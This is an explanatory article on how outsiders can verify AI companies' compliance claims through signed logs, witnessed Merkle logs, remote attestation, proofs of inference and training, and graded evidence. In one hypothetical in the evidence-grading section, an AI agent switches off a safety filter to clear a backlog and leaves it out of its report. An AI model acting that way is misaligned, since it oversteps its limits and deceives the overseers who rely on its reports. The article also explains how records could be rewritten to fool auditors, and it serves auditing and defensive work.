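# Third-Party Verification of AI Compliance Claims: Assurance Levels and What Auditors Can Check

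## What does it take for an outsider to check an AI company's claim?

In third-party verification of AI compliance claims, people independent of an AI company check what it says about its own systems and practices. A compliance claim is a company's statement that a system or practice meets a stated rule, standard or promise. Companies claim, for instance, that they tested a model before release or that their staff followed a published safety policy. Customers, insurers and governments act on these claims, usually with no way to test them.

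The example throughout is an invented but typical claim: "The model now serving customers is the version that passed our release tests, and its safety filter is on." A safety filter is a program that screens users' requests and the model's answers and blocks dangerous material.

NTIA, the US federal agency for telecommunications policy, has backed the view that the company should carry the burden of proof. Its *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) held AI companies responsible for proving, for as long as a system is in use, that it performs as claimed. The agency considered certification by independent bodies as one route, and recorded the objection that requiring it before release would favour large established firms over newcomers.

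### Documents, records and parties

A company can vouch for its own claim in a self-declaration, such as a letter from the head of safety stating that the filter is on. This gives an outsider nothing to test. The company can instead offer a checkable record, which an outsider can test without trusting whoever made it. For example, it could publish a fingerprint of the tested model's files, a short code that changes if any file changes. An auditor with access to the files can recompute the code and check whether it matches the published one.

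The terms for who does the checking come from product inspection. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, defines a first-party check as one that the product's provider carries out and a second-party check as one that a purchaser or user carries out. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. The category depends on who controls the check rather than who employs the checker, so an outside consultant who runs internal audits under the company's direction still counts as a first party.

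Sources differ on who counts as a second or third party. ISO/IEC's examples of second parties include regulators, because they represent consumers, whereas *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives government a separate role. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts as third-party anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. By that definition, another department of the same company might qualify, which the ISO/IEC definition would not allow. A third party can be independent and still be paid. Merkel (2021) notes in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a set of NIST slides, that third parties do have a financial interest in the assessment itself.

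ISO/IEC defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness" and applies the term to events that have already happened or results already obtained. Validation is confirming that a claim about future use is plausible. The example claim calls for verification because it concerns past tests and present settings, whereas a promise that the filter will stop next year's attackers would need validation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds evaluation, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, which can include both verification and evaluation. An auditor might verify every word of the example claim and still learn little about whether the model is safe, because the release tests may have been poor.

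### Two meanings of attestation

An attestation is a formal statement that something is so, and two trades use the word differently.

In auditing and certification, a person or organisation issues a statement that requirements are met. The standard definition, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, requires them to decide first that the evidence demonstrates this. The statement conveys assurance but gives no legal guarantee by itself. It is usually called a declaration when the provider issues it and a certification when an independent body does. Merkel describes declarations as by far the most common practice for products entering the world market, and points out that a public declaration lets other people verify or challenge it. A rival manufacturer can buy a toaster and test it, but an outsider needs an AI company's cooperation to inspect a filter on its servers.

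In computer security, the statement comes from a machine, through a procedure called remote attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the procedure and is published by the body responsible for the internet's technical standards. A component that is hard to tamper with measures the software on the machine, typically by computing its fingerprint, and signs the result with a secret key. In layered designs, each piece of software measures the next one before starting it. A verifier elsewhere compares the signed measurements with the values it expects and passes its finding to the "relying party", whoever must decide whether to deal with that machine. In the example, a server could report the fingerprint of the model it had loaded, and the verifier could compare it with the fingerprint of the tested version.

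Machine reports of this kind have begun to enter AI compliance. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, introduced a specification for hardware-signed records of the software an AI agent ran, the policies that applied to it and the tools it used (Infosecurity Magazine, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, 2026). An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending email, with little supervision. OPAQUE, the company that developed the specification, argues that written policies and configurations do not prove which controls stayed in force during a run. OPAQUE sells technology that fills this gap, but its argument is sound.

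An auditor's signed opinion can cover questions of judgement, such as whether the release tests were any good, though the auditor may be mistaken or too friendly to the company. A machine's signed report is much harder to forge but much narrower. It can establish which code the machine loaded, but not the quality of the tests that code passed. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the machine, from trust, which is a choice someone else makes about it.

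### Integrity, truth and coverage

Someone who receives a record supporting a claim has to ask whether anyone has altered it since it was made (integrity), whether its content is correct (truth), and whether it includes everything relevant (coverage). Readers often assume that an unaltered record is also correct and complete.

Suppose the head of safety signs a statement on 31 March that the filter ran all month. The signature is genuine and nobody has changed the file since, but the statement is false because an engineer had switched the filter off for two days to repair a fault and never mentioned it. Or suppose the company hands over a log from its American servers in which the filter screened every request. Each entry is accurate, but the filter was off on the European servers, which keep a different log, so anyone who takes the American log as evidence about customers in general will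 be wrong.

Accountants have long treated these last two problems separately, testing both whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies the distinction to AI in a hypothetical case. A firm claims that a person approves the emails its agent sends. The agent's log carries a valid signature and passes every check. But the firm's mail gateway, a separate system, shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the log shows only three. The auditor still cannot tell what happened. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

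The problem also occurs in real records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports a verification provider's measurements of its own register of 3,413 public addresses. The provider had to exclude 82 addresses because its instrument might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped at exactly the instrument's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Anyone can sign a correct fingerprint of such a reading, but it is evidence only about the part that the instrument read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want the maker of every important record to declare whether the observation was complete, what population it came from, and what the maker left out and why.

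Better logs kept by the company itself are not enough. Zhao shows why with a short proof, which also applies to the filter. In one possible version of March, the filter screened every request. In another, a batch of requests bypassed the filter and the company's software recorded nothing about it. The company's logs are identical in both versions, so if they are the only evidence, any rule an auditor applies to them must give the same verdict in both. A verdict of "supported" would be wrong in the second. Signing the logs does not change this. The proof generously assumes that the company may omit entries but never invents them. In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. Cryptographic chaining of that log, a technique for exposing later edits, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software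 flagged all 28.

This makes a claim far easier to refute than to support. One authenticated answer that reached a customer unfiltered contradicts the example claim. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any such answer.

### What the example claim leaves open

Zhao would have the auditor and the company settle four things before anyone opens a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records required and who writes them, and the rule by which those records decide the matter. The records must also be obtainable. "Our agent is safe" fails at once. The example claim does better, but an outsider would still need to know a good deal in order to believe it:

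- Which version the company tested, and what counts as the same version. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, may be identical while the instructions, tools or filter settings around them have changed.
- What the release tests were, what result counted as a pass, and whether the company fixed that threshold before it saw the results.
- Whether every machine that serves customers runs the tested version, or only the machines that the auditor happened to see.
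- What "on" means. A setting shows what a system could do, as Zhao observes, and only a record of the run shows what it did. A filter can be on in the settings while some requests bypass it.
- Who the "customers" are. Brundage and colleagues note that developers give certain customers access to systems with fewer guardrails.
- When "now" is. An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues warn, because companies keep changing their systems.
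- Who wrote each record, and who could have changed it afterwards.

Existing guidance is more helpful for checking the model than the filter. A NIST draft on public AI documentation, which Zhao examined, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no set place for controls around the model. If a record that the claim depends on is missing, Zhao would have the auditor return a verdict of "undecidable" and name the record. That seems right, because a lost log is itself a failing but does not prove that the filter was off.

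### Why publication is not enough

Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish more, but argue that this would still not settle claims like this one. Some details ought to stay confidential. A full account of how a filter recognises requests about biological weapons would help people get round it, so developers already withhold parts of their analysis of such threats. Other systems run only inside the company, where the public cannot test them.

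Interpreting what companies do publish takes expertise. A test score means little unless the reader knows the conditions of the test, and even a specialist cannot tell from what is published whether the company softened a bad result or left it out. The company has an interest in giving a favourable account, a problem Brundage and colleagues describe as firms "checking their own homework".

If a company publishes the fingerprint of the model it tested, an auditor can later detect whether the company has substituted another model, but only after gaining access. Financial auditors already get this kind of access. They read confidential books and publish a conclusion that outsiders rely on. Brundage and colleagues want the same for the leading AI companies. They report that developers who now let outsiders in mostly do so under private contracts, and can influence the timing and scope of the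 work and what becomes public. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that while an internal reviewer may have a conflict of interest, a third party may never see the critical data.

### Grades for evidence and grades for audits

Some records are much harder to fake than others, and some audits go much deeper. "Attestation assurance levels" is a loose name for proposals that try to rank such differences, and no single standard governs it. OVERT's *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (2026), a proposed standard for proving that safety controls actually ran, uses the exact phrase for four levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Glacis' *The OVERT standard for AI governance evidence* explains that they run from the operator's own word to independent proof. Glacis wrote the first draft of OVERT and sells products that generate such proof.

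Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise grade evidence, ranking records from 0 to 3 by who could have altered them without detection. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels grade the whole audit by how much the auditors could see, how much they had to take on trust, and whether they could rule out deliberate deception. These levels also run from AAL-1 to AAL-4, so "AAL-3" is ambiguous unless the scheme is named.

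An audit can earn a high grade of one kind without earning a high grade of the other. The log from the American servers might be impossible to forge, and so earn the top grade for evidence, even though the auditors never asked about Europe. Or auditors might spend months inside the company, interviewing staff and reading internal files, but base their conclusion about the filter on a log that any of the company's engineers could have rewritten.

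## How can a record be checked without trusting whoever made it?

A company that keeps its own log can usually rewrite it. Cryptography can't prevent this, but it lets an outsider detect the change by keeping a fingerprint of the log, which can be as short as one line of characters. With special hardware or much more demanding mathematics, an outsider can also check which program a machine loaded and which model wrote a given answer. A fingerprint takes almost no computing to make, while a full proof that a large model produced a piece of text takes dozens of times as much computing as the model needs to read that text.

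### Fingerprints, signatures and chains

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The widely used formula SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one.

Comparing file sizes can miss changes that comparing hashes detects. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements of public web addresses in which the hashes of 298 pages changed between visits. Of those pages, 294 had the same length as before, so a check on file size would have missed nearly every change.

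An auditor can compare the served model's hash with the published one without trusting anyone, but still needs to know where the published hash came from. If the company published the hash of a model that never took the release tests, a match does not show that the served model was tested. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, also complicates the comparison because it completely changes the hash. Companies often quantise their models, and staff may still call the result the same model, so the auditor needs separate evidence that one came from the other.

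A digital signature ties a file to a signer. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. Signing and checking take a fraction of a second. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent can release software only after three separate services have each signed one claim: that the tests passed, that people approved the code, and that a security scan found no serious flaw. Each signature also covers an identifier for this particular release and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse an old approval. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the system shows who signed a claim but not whether the claim is true, and that a leaked key defeats the system.

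Having different parties sign different facts in a record helps, because a company that wanted to fake a test result would need the cooperation, or the signing key, of whoever ran the tests. A company's signature on its own record adds much less. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) dismisses signed receipts from AI providers as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 1, its hash no longer matches the copy inside entry 2. To hide the change, they have to rewrite entry 2, which breaks the link to entry 3, and so on to the end of the log.

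A company can rewrite its own log even when the entries are signed and chained by hashes. Suppose the log correctly records that the filter went off on 12 March. In April, someone with access to the database changes the entry, recomputes every later hash and signs the new entries with the company's key. Every link matches and every signature is genuine, so an auditor who first sees the log in May cannot detect the change. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) concede that an operator who controls both the database and the signing key could do this to the log that their own company, Aurite AI, builds for AI agents. They say the chain gives evidence of the change only to someone who holds an earlier export.

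Suppose a customer downloaded the log on 31 March. The customer's and auditor's copies now differ from 12 March onward, and both carry the company's signature, so the company cannot easily blame the customer for the difference. But the customer's copy can reveal only changes made after the download. If the engineer had altered the entry on the evening of 12 March, the customer's copy would contain the false version too.

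An export can also leave things out. Oswal and Cadeddu want each export to state which period it covers and whether it is complete, and to answer "no" whenever the software cannot tell. They admit they got this wrong at first.

### Witnessed logs

In a witnessed log, outsiders regularly receive a short summary of the log, check that it extends the previous one, and countersign it. This is safer than relying on a customer who happened to keep a copy. The summary is usually the root of a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs until one remains.

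A log might hold four daily records about the filter, the second of which reads "off from 10:00 to 14:00". Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses two-digit numbers and a toy formula for combining them. The formula multiplies the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. The fingerprints of records 1 and 2 are 17 and 42, which combine to 45 (51 + 294 = 345).

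| | Original log | After someone rewrites record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | 17 | 17 |
| Record 2 | 42 | 57 |
| Record 3 | 08 | 08 |
| Record 4 | 63 | 63 |
| Records 1 and 2 combined | 45 | 50 |
| Records 3 and 4 combined | 65 | 65 |
| Root | 90 | 05 |

The witnesses countersign the root, 90. Later, an auditor asks for record 2. The company hands over the record and an inclusion proof, here the numbers 17 and 65. The auditor fingerprints the record and gets 42, combines 17 with 42 to get 45, and combines 45 with 65 to get 90. That is the number the witnesses signed, so the record is the one that was in the log that day.

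If the company has changed the record to "on all day", which has the fingerprint 57, the same steps lead the auditor to 50 and then to 05, which does not match 90. The company could look for other helper numbers that lead back to 90, and with the toy formula it would soon find some (replacing 65 with 20 works). Nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256 in a realistic amount of time.

The proof stays small as the log grows. For a log of about a million records, it contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. In a simple chain, the auditor might have to follow every link between the record and the last trusted entry. The auditor never sees the other records, and the witnesses don't need to see any, so the company can keep its log confidential.

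The auditor must still trust the witnesses. A rewritten log can pass if all the witnesses collude with the company, or if the company shows different roots to different witnesses who never compare them. The auditor should therefore get the root from the witnesses, not the company. Web browsers already rely on a similar scheme, certificate transparency, for the certificates that authenticate websites. Ghanem and Al-Bander use it as their model and note that it exposes tampering after the company has committed to a record, but not a record that was false from the start.

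### Remote attestation, step by step

To detect a record that was false when it was written, an auditor needs evidence from a layer below the software that the company controls. In ordinary logging, the evidence comes from the same source that is under suspicion, as Sokolov notes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026).

Remote attestation gives the job of witness to a chip. In the RATS architecture, which Birkholz and colleagues set out for the internet standards body, the IETF, the server under examination is called the Attester. A check by the Verifier on a server that should be running the tested model goes as follows:

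1. Measurement. As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it. The chip folds each hash into a protected register by hashing the register's old value together with the new measurement. The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded, much like the last link of a hash chain.
2. Fresh challenge. The Verifier sends a random number that it has never used before, known as a nonce. Without it, the company could replay a report from a day when everything was in order.
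3. Hardware signature. The chip signs the register values and the nonce with a key that it holds. The signed bundle, or quote, is the Evidence.
4. Comparison. The Verifier checks the signature against the hardware maker's Endorsements, which are statements about the chip and its keys. It then checks the nonce and compares the register values with Reference Values, the hashes that the approved software should produce.
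5. Decision. The Verifier sends its Attestation Results to the Relying Party, which decides whether to deal with the server.

Sokolov ran a small version of this on a workstation. With the expected software and a fresh nonce, the check succeeded. When Sokolov altered the measurement that stood for the model, the signature was still valid but the register values no longer matched. A replayed quote failed the nonce check. Sokolov also bound a record of an AI agent's action to the quote, and a forged record failed too. The chip was emulated in software and the model's measurement was a stand-in, so the experiment shows that the procedure works but not that any real machine is secure.

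Attestation only identifies code, so an approved filter will pass every time even if it misses half of all dangerous requests. If the company supplies the Reference Values and nobody else has examined the code behind them, a match shows only that the server runs what the company intended. The attestation must also measure the model. Many attestations cover only the software that starts the machine, and Sokolov notes that not every deployment today measures the model.

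The Verifier must also trust the hardware maker, which controls the root keys and writes the firmware. Researchers have published weaknesses in several products of this type, so the Verifier must track which versions can still be trusted. Song adds that the method works only on particular processors, which exclude some of the specialised chips that large companies use to run AI, such as TPUs and Trainium.

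### Safety tests in a sealed area

When an auditor wants to test a secret model with secret questions, the company will not hand over the weights, and the auditor will not hand over the questions because the company could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send their material to a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot see into.

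The sealed area starts from a publicly known software image and creates a new key pair. A remote attestation shows both sides that this image is running and that the public key belongs to it. The company then encrypts its model with that key, and the auditor encrypts the test program and questions with it. The tests run inside the sealed area, which releases only a single overall result and an attestation binding that result to the hashes of the model, test program and questions. A public log stores the attestation.

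When the company later loads a model into another sealed area to serve customers, the software there looks up the attestation and stops if the model's hash does not match. Each answer then comes with a signed statement linking it to the customer's question, the model and the test result. An earlier attested step can also create a quantised copy of the model inside the sealed area and record both hashes, which links the copy to the full model.

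Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (another word for weights), quantised to 4 bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three test sets, covering knowledge questions, summarisation and toxic content. It processed 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the sealed area, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without it, and $0.12 on the graphics processor. Sealing roughly doubled the price, then, and most of the 48-fold gap comes from using an ordinary processor at all. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the unsealed processor with the graphics processor.)

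Some newer graphics processors, such as Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip, have protected modes of their own. Schnabl and colleagues expected a mature version of their system using such chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. That would be acceptable for release tests, which a company runs only occasionally.

The compression is a more awkward problem, because an attested score for a compressed model is only approximate evidence about the full one. The quantised model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. Both sides also have to trust Amazon, which supplies both the protected hardware and the cloud in this prototype. Repeating the test on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which maker to trust, but it would also make a leak more likely,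 since one broken product is enough to expose the secrets.

### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof of inference can be checked without trusting the hardware maker. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. Providers can save money on inference in many ways without telling anyone. Song's examples include switching to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights less precisely, cutting off part of the conversation, reducing reasoning effort, and reusing an old answer to a similar question.

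An auditor who holds the weights, the complete input and the random numbers used to pick each word may not need such a proof, because they can run the request again and compare the results. Song accepts that methods of this kind work with this access, but customers of a closed model and auditors who aren't allowed to see the weights never have it.

The proof begins with a commitment, a short string like a Merkle root that fixes the weights without revealing them. After answering, the provider writes out the computation as equations between whole numbers, in which every intermediate result has to follow from earlier ones. The proof system encodes these numbers as polynomials, and the checker tests a claim about them at one random point, because checking every equation would take as long as running the model. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the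 point comes from a set of *p* numbers, a false claim therefore passes with a probability of at most *d*/*p*, which is negligible when *p* is large enough. The provider usually has to derive the random point by hashing everything it has already committed to, so that it cannot choose a point where a false claim would pass. If the system also masks the numbers so that the checker learns nothing about the weights, the result is a zero-knowledge proof.

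These proofs have become much faster. The compiler ZKML needed about an hour for GPT-2, a model from 2019 with roughly 100 million parameters. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports as proving 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026), which presents a rival system of that name, gives rates from which one can work out the time per token:

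| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 | About 0.39 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One newer graphics processor | About 0.02 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 and 24 processor cores | About 0.009 seconds | Yes |

Better hardware accounts for part of the progress. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 4% of its parameters for any one token, so it takes less computation to prove than its size suggests. Published times call for some caution as well. zkLLM's developers reported 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a rerun that took about 25.5 minutes for a smaller model. The rerun used a different version and a slower card. Across the systems in that comparison,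 proving took between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token, and checking a proof took between milliseconds and seconds.

A reply of 1,000 tokens would thus keep one H100 busy for about nine seconds with FlashProve. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long per processor as an efficient commercial set-up needs to read the same text. A company could hardly do that for every answer, but it could for a random sample or for disputed answers. The test also used a context of only 1,024 tokens, a page or two of text. *Sable* notes that at this length, comparing each token with all the others is still a small part of the computation. That part grows quickly in long conversations. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could one day help verify whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference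 prototype for MoE models* that the code is public, so outsiders can test it.

Song's main objection is that these systems prove results about a version of the model converted to whole numbers, while commercial models calculate with rounded decimal numbers. The two versions can give different answers in long texts or when two words are almost equally likely, and an honest provider then cannot prove the answer it gave. This is a serious problem for an audit, because auditors should be able to treat a missing proof as a warning sign.

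### Checking only a sample

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, checks the real calculation but only at randomly chosen points. If a share *s* of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is (1 − *s*)^*k*. With half the work wrong and 105 checks, that is 1 in 2^105. Even a provider that tried 2^64 times would have only a 1 in 2^41 chance of getting a false proof accepted. If only a tenth of the work is wrong, detecting it with the same confidence takes 691 checks instead of 105, so a proof takes about 6.6 times the resources.

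At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the words in every answer and always pass. Song argues that realistic cheating is less finely tuned, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes all of the work for that answer wrong. That is plausible for a provider that wants to save money, but less so for one that wants to hide something specific from an auditor. FlashProve-Next is also at an early stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, with fewer checks than the default, and Song has yet to establish that this faster version keeps the weights secret. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports sampled proofs for the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, but only from a single run.

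*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires even less computation and uses little more than a Merkle tree. The server commits to the value of every artificial neuron during a run. The checker picks one neuron in the output layer, asks for its value and the values that fed into it, and recalculates the neuron's value with the correct weights. The checker then does the same for one of the neurons that fed into it, and continues back to the original input. Isolated spot checks did not work because the differences between two models typically appeared only in the late layers, so a check on an early layer would pass.

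In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. It detected substantially different models, and Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge a passing record but failed. Their failure is weaker evidence than a mathematical guarantee, since a cleverer forgery might succeed. The opened values also reveal some information about the model, which matters if its weights are secret.

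For the example claim, even a perfect proof of inference would show only that the tested weights produced an answer, and a safety filter is often a separate program. Song leaves such external classifiers out of the first version of FlashProve-Next and suggests a separate commitment for each. Until a company makes that commitment, the proof does not cover the filter.

### Proofs about training

Claims about training are harder to prove because a training run is much longer than a single answer. At each step, the model processes a batch of data, the software adjusts every weight, and the next step starts from the adjusted weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists proving times for earlier systems. One of them, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove one step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days, for a model thousands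 of times smaller than a leading language model. Another system needed 100 hours to prove that the training of a model with 41,000 parameters had followed a stated privacy method.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove a test result instead of the run. The auditor first fixes what the test will measure, and the company commits to its weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the company cannot tune the model to them. The company then returns a score with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights achieve it on those texts. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and texts of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds, and for 13 billion parameters it took 131 seconds. The auditor's check took less than half a second.

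Those times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on made-up numbers, not timings of complete proofs. Although the title refers to a "proof of training", the method does not show which data the company used or how it trained the model. This hardly matters for a claim about release tests, because the auditor wants the score, but it means the method cannot help check a claim such as "we did not train on customers' conversations".

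In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a way to verify the training run itself. In their design, the company publishes a hash that covers the model's architecture, its initial weights and a Merkle root of the training data. During training, the processors compute Merkle roots of intermediate results at every step and link them in a chain. The auditor later picks steps at random. For each one, the company reloads the stored weights, repeats the step and proves in zero knowledge that the results match what it committed to. Because the data has a Merkle root, the company can also prove that a batch came from the declared dataset without revealing the rest.

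On its own, this would have the same weakness as a log that nobody witnesses, because a company could invent a consistent set of commitments for a training run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues address this with a device that the auditor owns and attaches to the network between the machines to hash the traffic as it passes. The company's commitments then have to match the device's record, which the company did not write.

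They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, not counting the cost of producing the proofs. Earlier analysts had put the overhead of proving training at around 500,000 times the cost of the training itself. Most of the added cost in the new estimate comes from forcing the processors to give exactly the same result every time, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on a model with 7 billion parameters. For a model with 405 billion parameters, storing the weights from the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large computing cluster.

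Nobody has built the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype would take about 36 months, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The auditor's device cannot monitor traffic between processors inside the same machine. The design also leaves out training spread across several data centres, reinforcement learning after the main run, and models such as Llama 4 Maverick that use only some of their parameters at a time. These omissions cover much of how companies train leading models today. For now, an auditor who wants to know what went into a model has to rely on the company's records and on how well the company protected them from its own staff.

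## How are pieces of evidence graded?

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed a scale that grades a record from E0 to E3 by who could have falsified it without detection. The grade does not depend on how detailed the record is or how many internal files the auditor saw.

### Four evidence grades

The scheme distinguishes the AI agent, the operator who runs it and the provider who supplies its model, because each could falsify a record.

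- E0 is the agent's own account of what it did.
- E1 is a log that the provider controls and the agent cannot edit.
- E2 is a signed record in a witnessed log.
- E3 is a record made under attested execution, which means that a chip has vouched for the code that wrote it. Cryptographic proofs of inference could also earn this grade as they mature.

Each grade exposes everything the grade below it does, and E1 to E3 each add something. In the table, "committing" means sending the log's root to the witnesses.

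| Tampering | E0 | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits its own record | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The operator or host rewrites a record later | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| The provider rewrites a record later | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| The provider invents a record before committing to it | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed |
| An attacker breaks the chip's protection | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

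Suppose an AI agent manages the servers in the example claim, and on 12 March it turns off the safety filter for four hours to clear a backlog of requests.

At E0, the auditor has only the agent's monthly report that the tested model ran all month with its filter on. If the agent left out those four hours, the auditor has no evidence that contradicts the report.

At E1, the company's logging system recorded the switch-off, and the agent does not have permission to edit that log. The auditor can find the gap unless an engineer with database access deleted the entry first.

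At E2, outside witnesses countersigned the log's root that night. If the engineer deletes the entry in April, the log's root will no longer match the one they countersigned. But the company could have programmed its logging software beforehand to record the filter as "on" even when it was off. The witnesses would then have unknowingly countersigned the root of a log that contained a false entry.

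At E3, the chip reports which model, filter and logging program the server loaded, and ties the key that signs the log to that code. A rigged logging program has a different fingerprint, so the auditor sees a mismatch. To get around this, the company would have to break the chip's protection or persuade the auditor to approve the rigged program. Sokolov compares a signed log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and hardware attestation to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer.

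Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the scale mainly for businesses that use agents built on someone else's model. A leading AI company is often both operator and provider, which makes E1 worth much less. A log the company controls protects the auditor against deception by the AI system but not by the company. E1 is therefore no better than E0 for checking whether the company is telling the truth, and E2 helps only with lies the company thought of later.

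### The weakest load-bearing record

A conclusion usually rests on several records. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the evidence as a whole by its weakest load-bearing record, meaning a record without which the conclusion would fail. The example claim needs at least three records, showing which model passed the release tests, which model the servers loaded, and whether the filter ran. If both server records are E3 but the test result is in a company file that any member of the testing team can edit, the evidence for the whole claim is E1, because someone could have typed the name of the model on the servers into the test report.

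The lowest of those three grades should apply to the evidence as a whole, because a company that wants to deceive the auditor will falsify whichever record is easiest to falsify. Averaging the grades would give 2.3, which would wrongly suggest that the evidence can withstand a company rewriting its own files. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle to automated reasoning. In its proof system, a program can lower the grade of a piece of evidence but never raise it, so a conclusion cannot have a higher grade than its weakest premise.

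The auditor can often avoid a poor overall grade by splitting the claim and grading each part separately. A customer learns more from seeing "the filter ran" graded E3 and "this model passed the tests" graded E1 than from a single E1 for both.

The rule can be gamed, because someone has to decide which records a conclusion depends on, and an auditor who wants a better grade could describe an inconvenient record as background. The protocol makes this harder by requiring a report whose conclusions a third party can trace to particular records. The third party can also regrade a sample of those records.

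### Coverage as a separate declaration

Even an E3 record can mislead if it covers less than the reader thinks. In the web register of Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure, 82 readings may be partial, and signing or attesting them would not have made them complete. A log that recorded only page lengths could have earned the top grade and still missed 294 of the register's 298 changed pages.

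If Ghanem and Al-Bander had added a fifth grade for complete records, the grades would no longer form a single order. An E2 record always exposes more tampering than an E1 record, but a company might hold a complete log that its engineers can rewrite and an incomplete log that nobody can forge, and neither log is better in every respect.

The grade does not include coverage. Instead, every load-bearing record must carry a declaration of scope (completeness, population and exclusions). If a record has no such declaration, the auditor may draw conclusions only about what it captured. For example, an auditor could use an E3 log from the American servers with no declared scope to draw conclusions about the requests in that log, but not about customers in Europe. The final report also states what share of the load-bearing records had a declared scope.

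A weakness of this rule is that the declaration comes from whoever made the record. A third party can check the exclusions against the stated population, but this will not reveal the omission if the company left a data centre out of its list of servers. The auditor needs another source for the list, such as electricity bills or cloud invoices.

Certisyn also has a commercial interest in the subject. In September 2026, it filed a licence statement, as patent holder or applicant, for a draft internet specification on attesting coverage (Certisyn, 2026). It may therefore profit if auditors start to demand such declarations. The case for declaring scope doesn't depend on Certisyn's figures, though, because a partial check clearly leaves the rest unchecked.

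### Two more axes for the auditor

Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the auditor, because good evidence is of little use to an auditor who doesn't want to find problems or can't see them. The P axis (for "principal") concerns who controls the auditor. The S axis (for "substrate") concerns how many technical components an AI auditor shares with the system it audits.

| Grade | P: who controls the auditor | S: what an AI auditor shares with the audited system |
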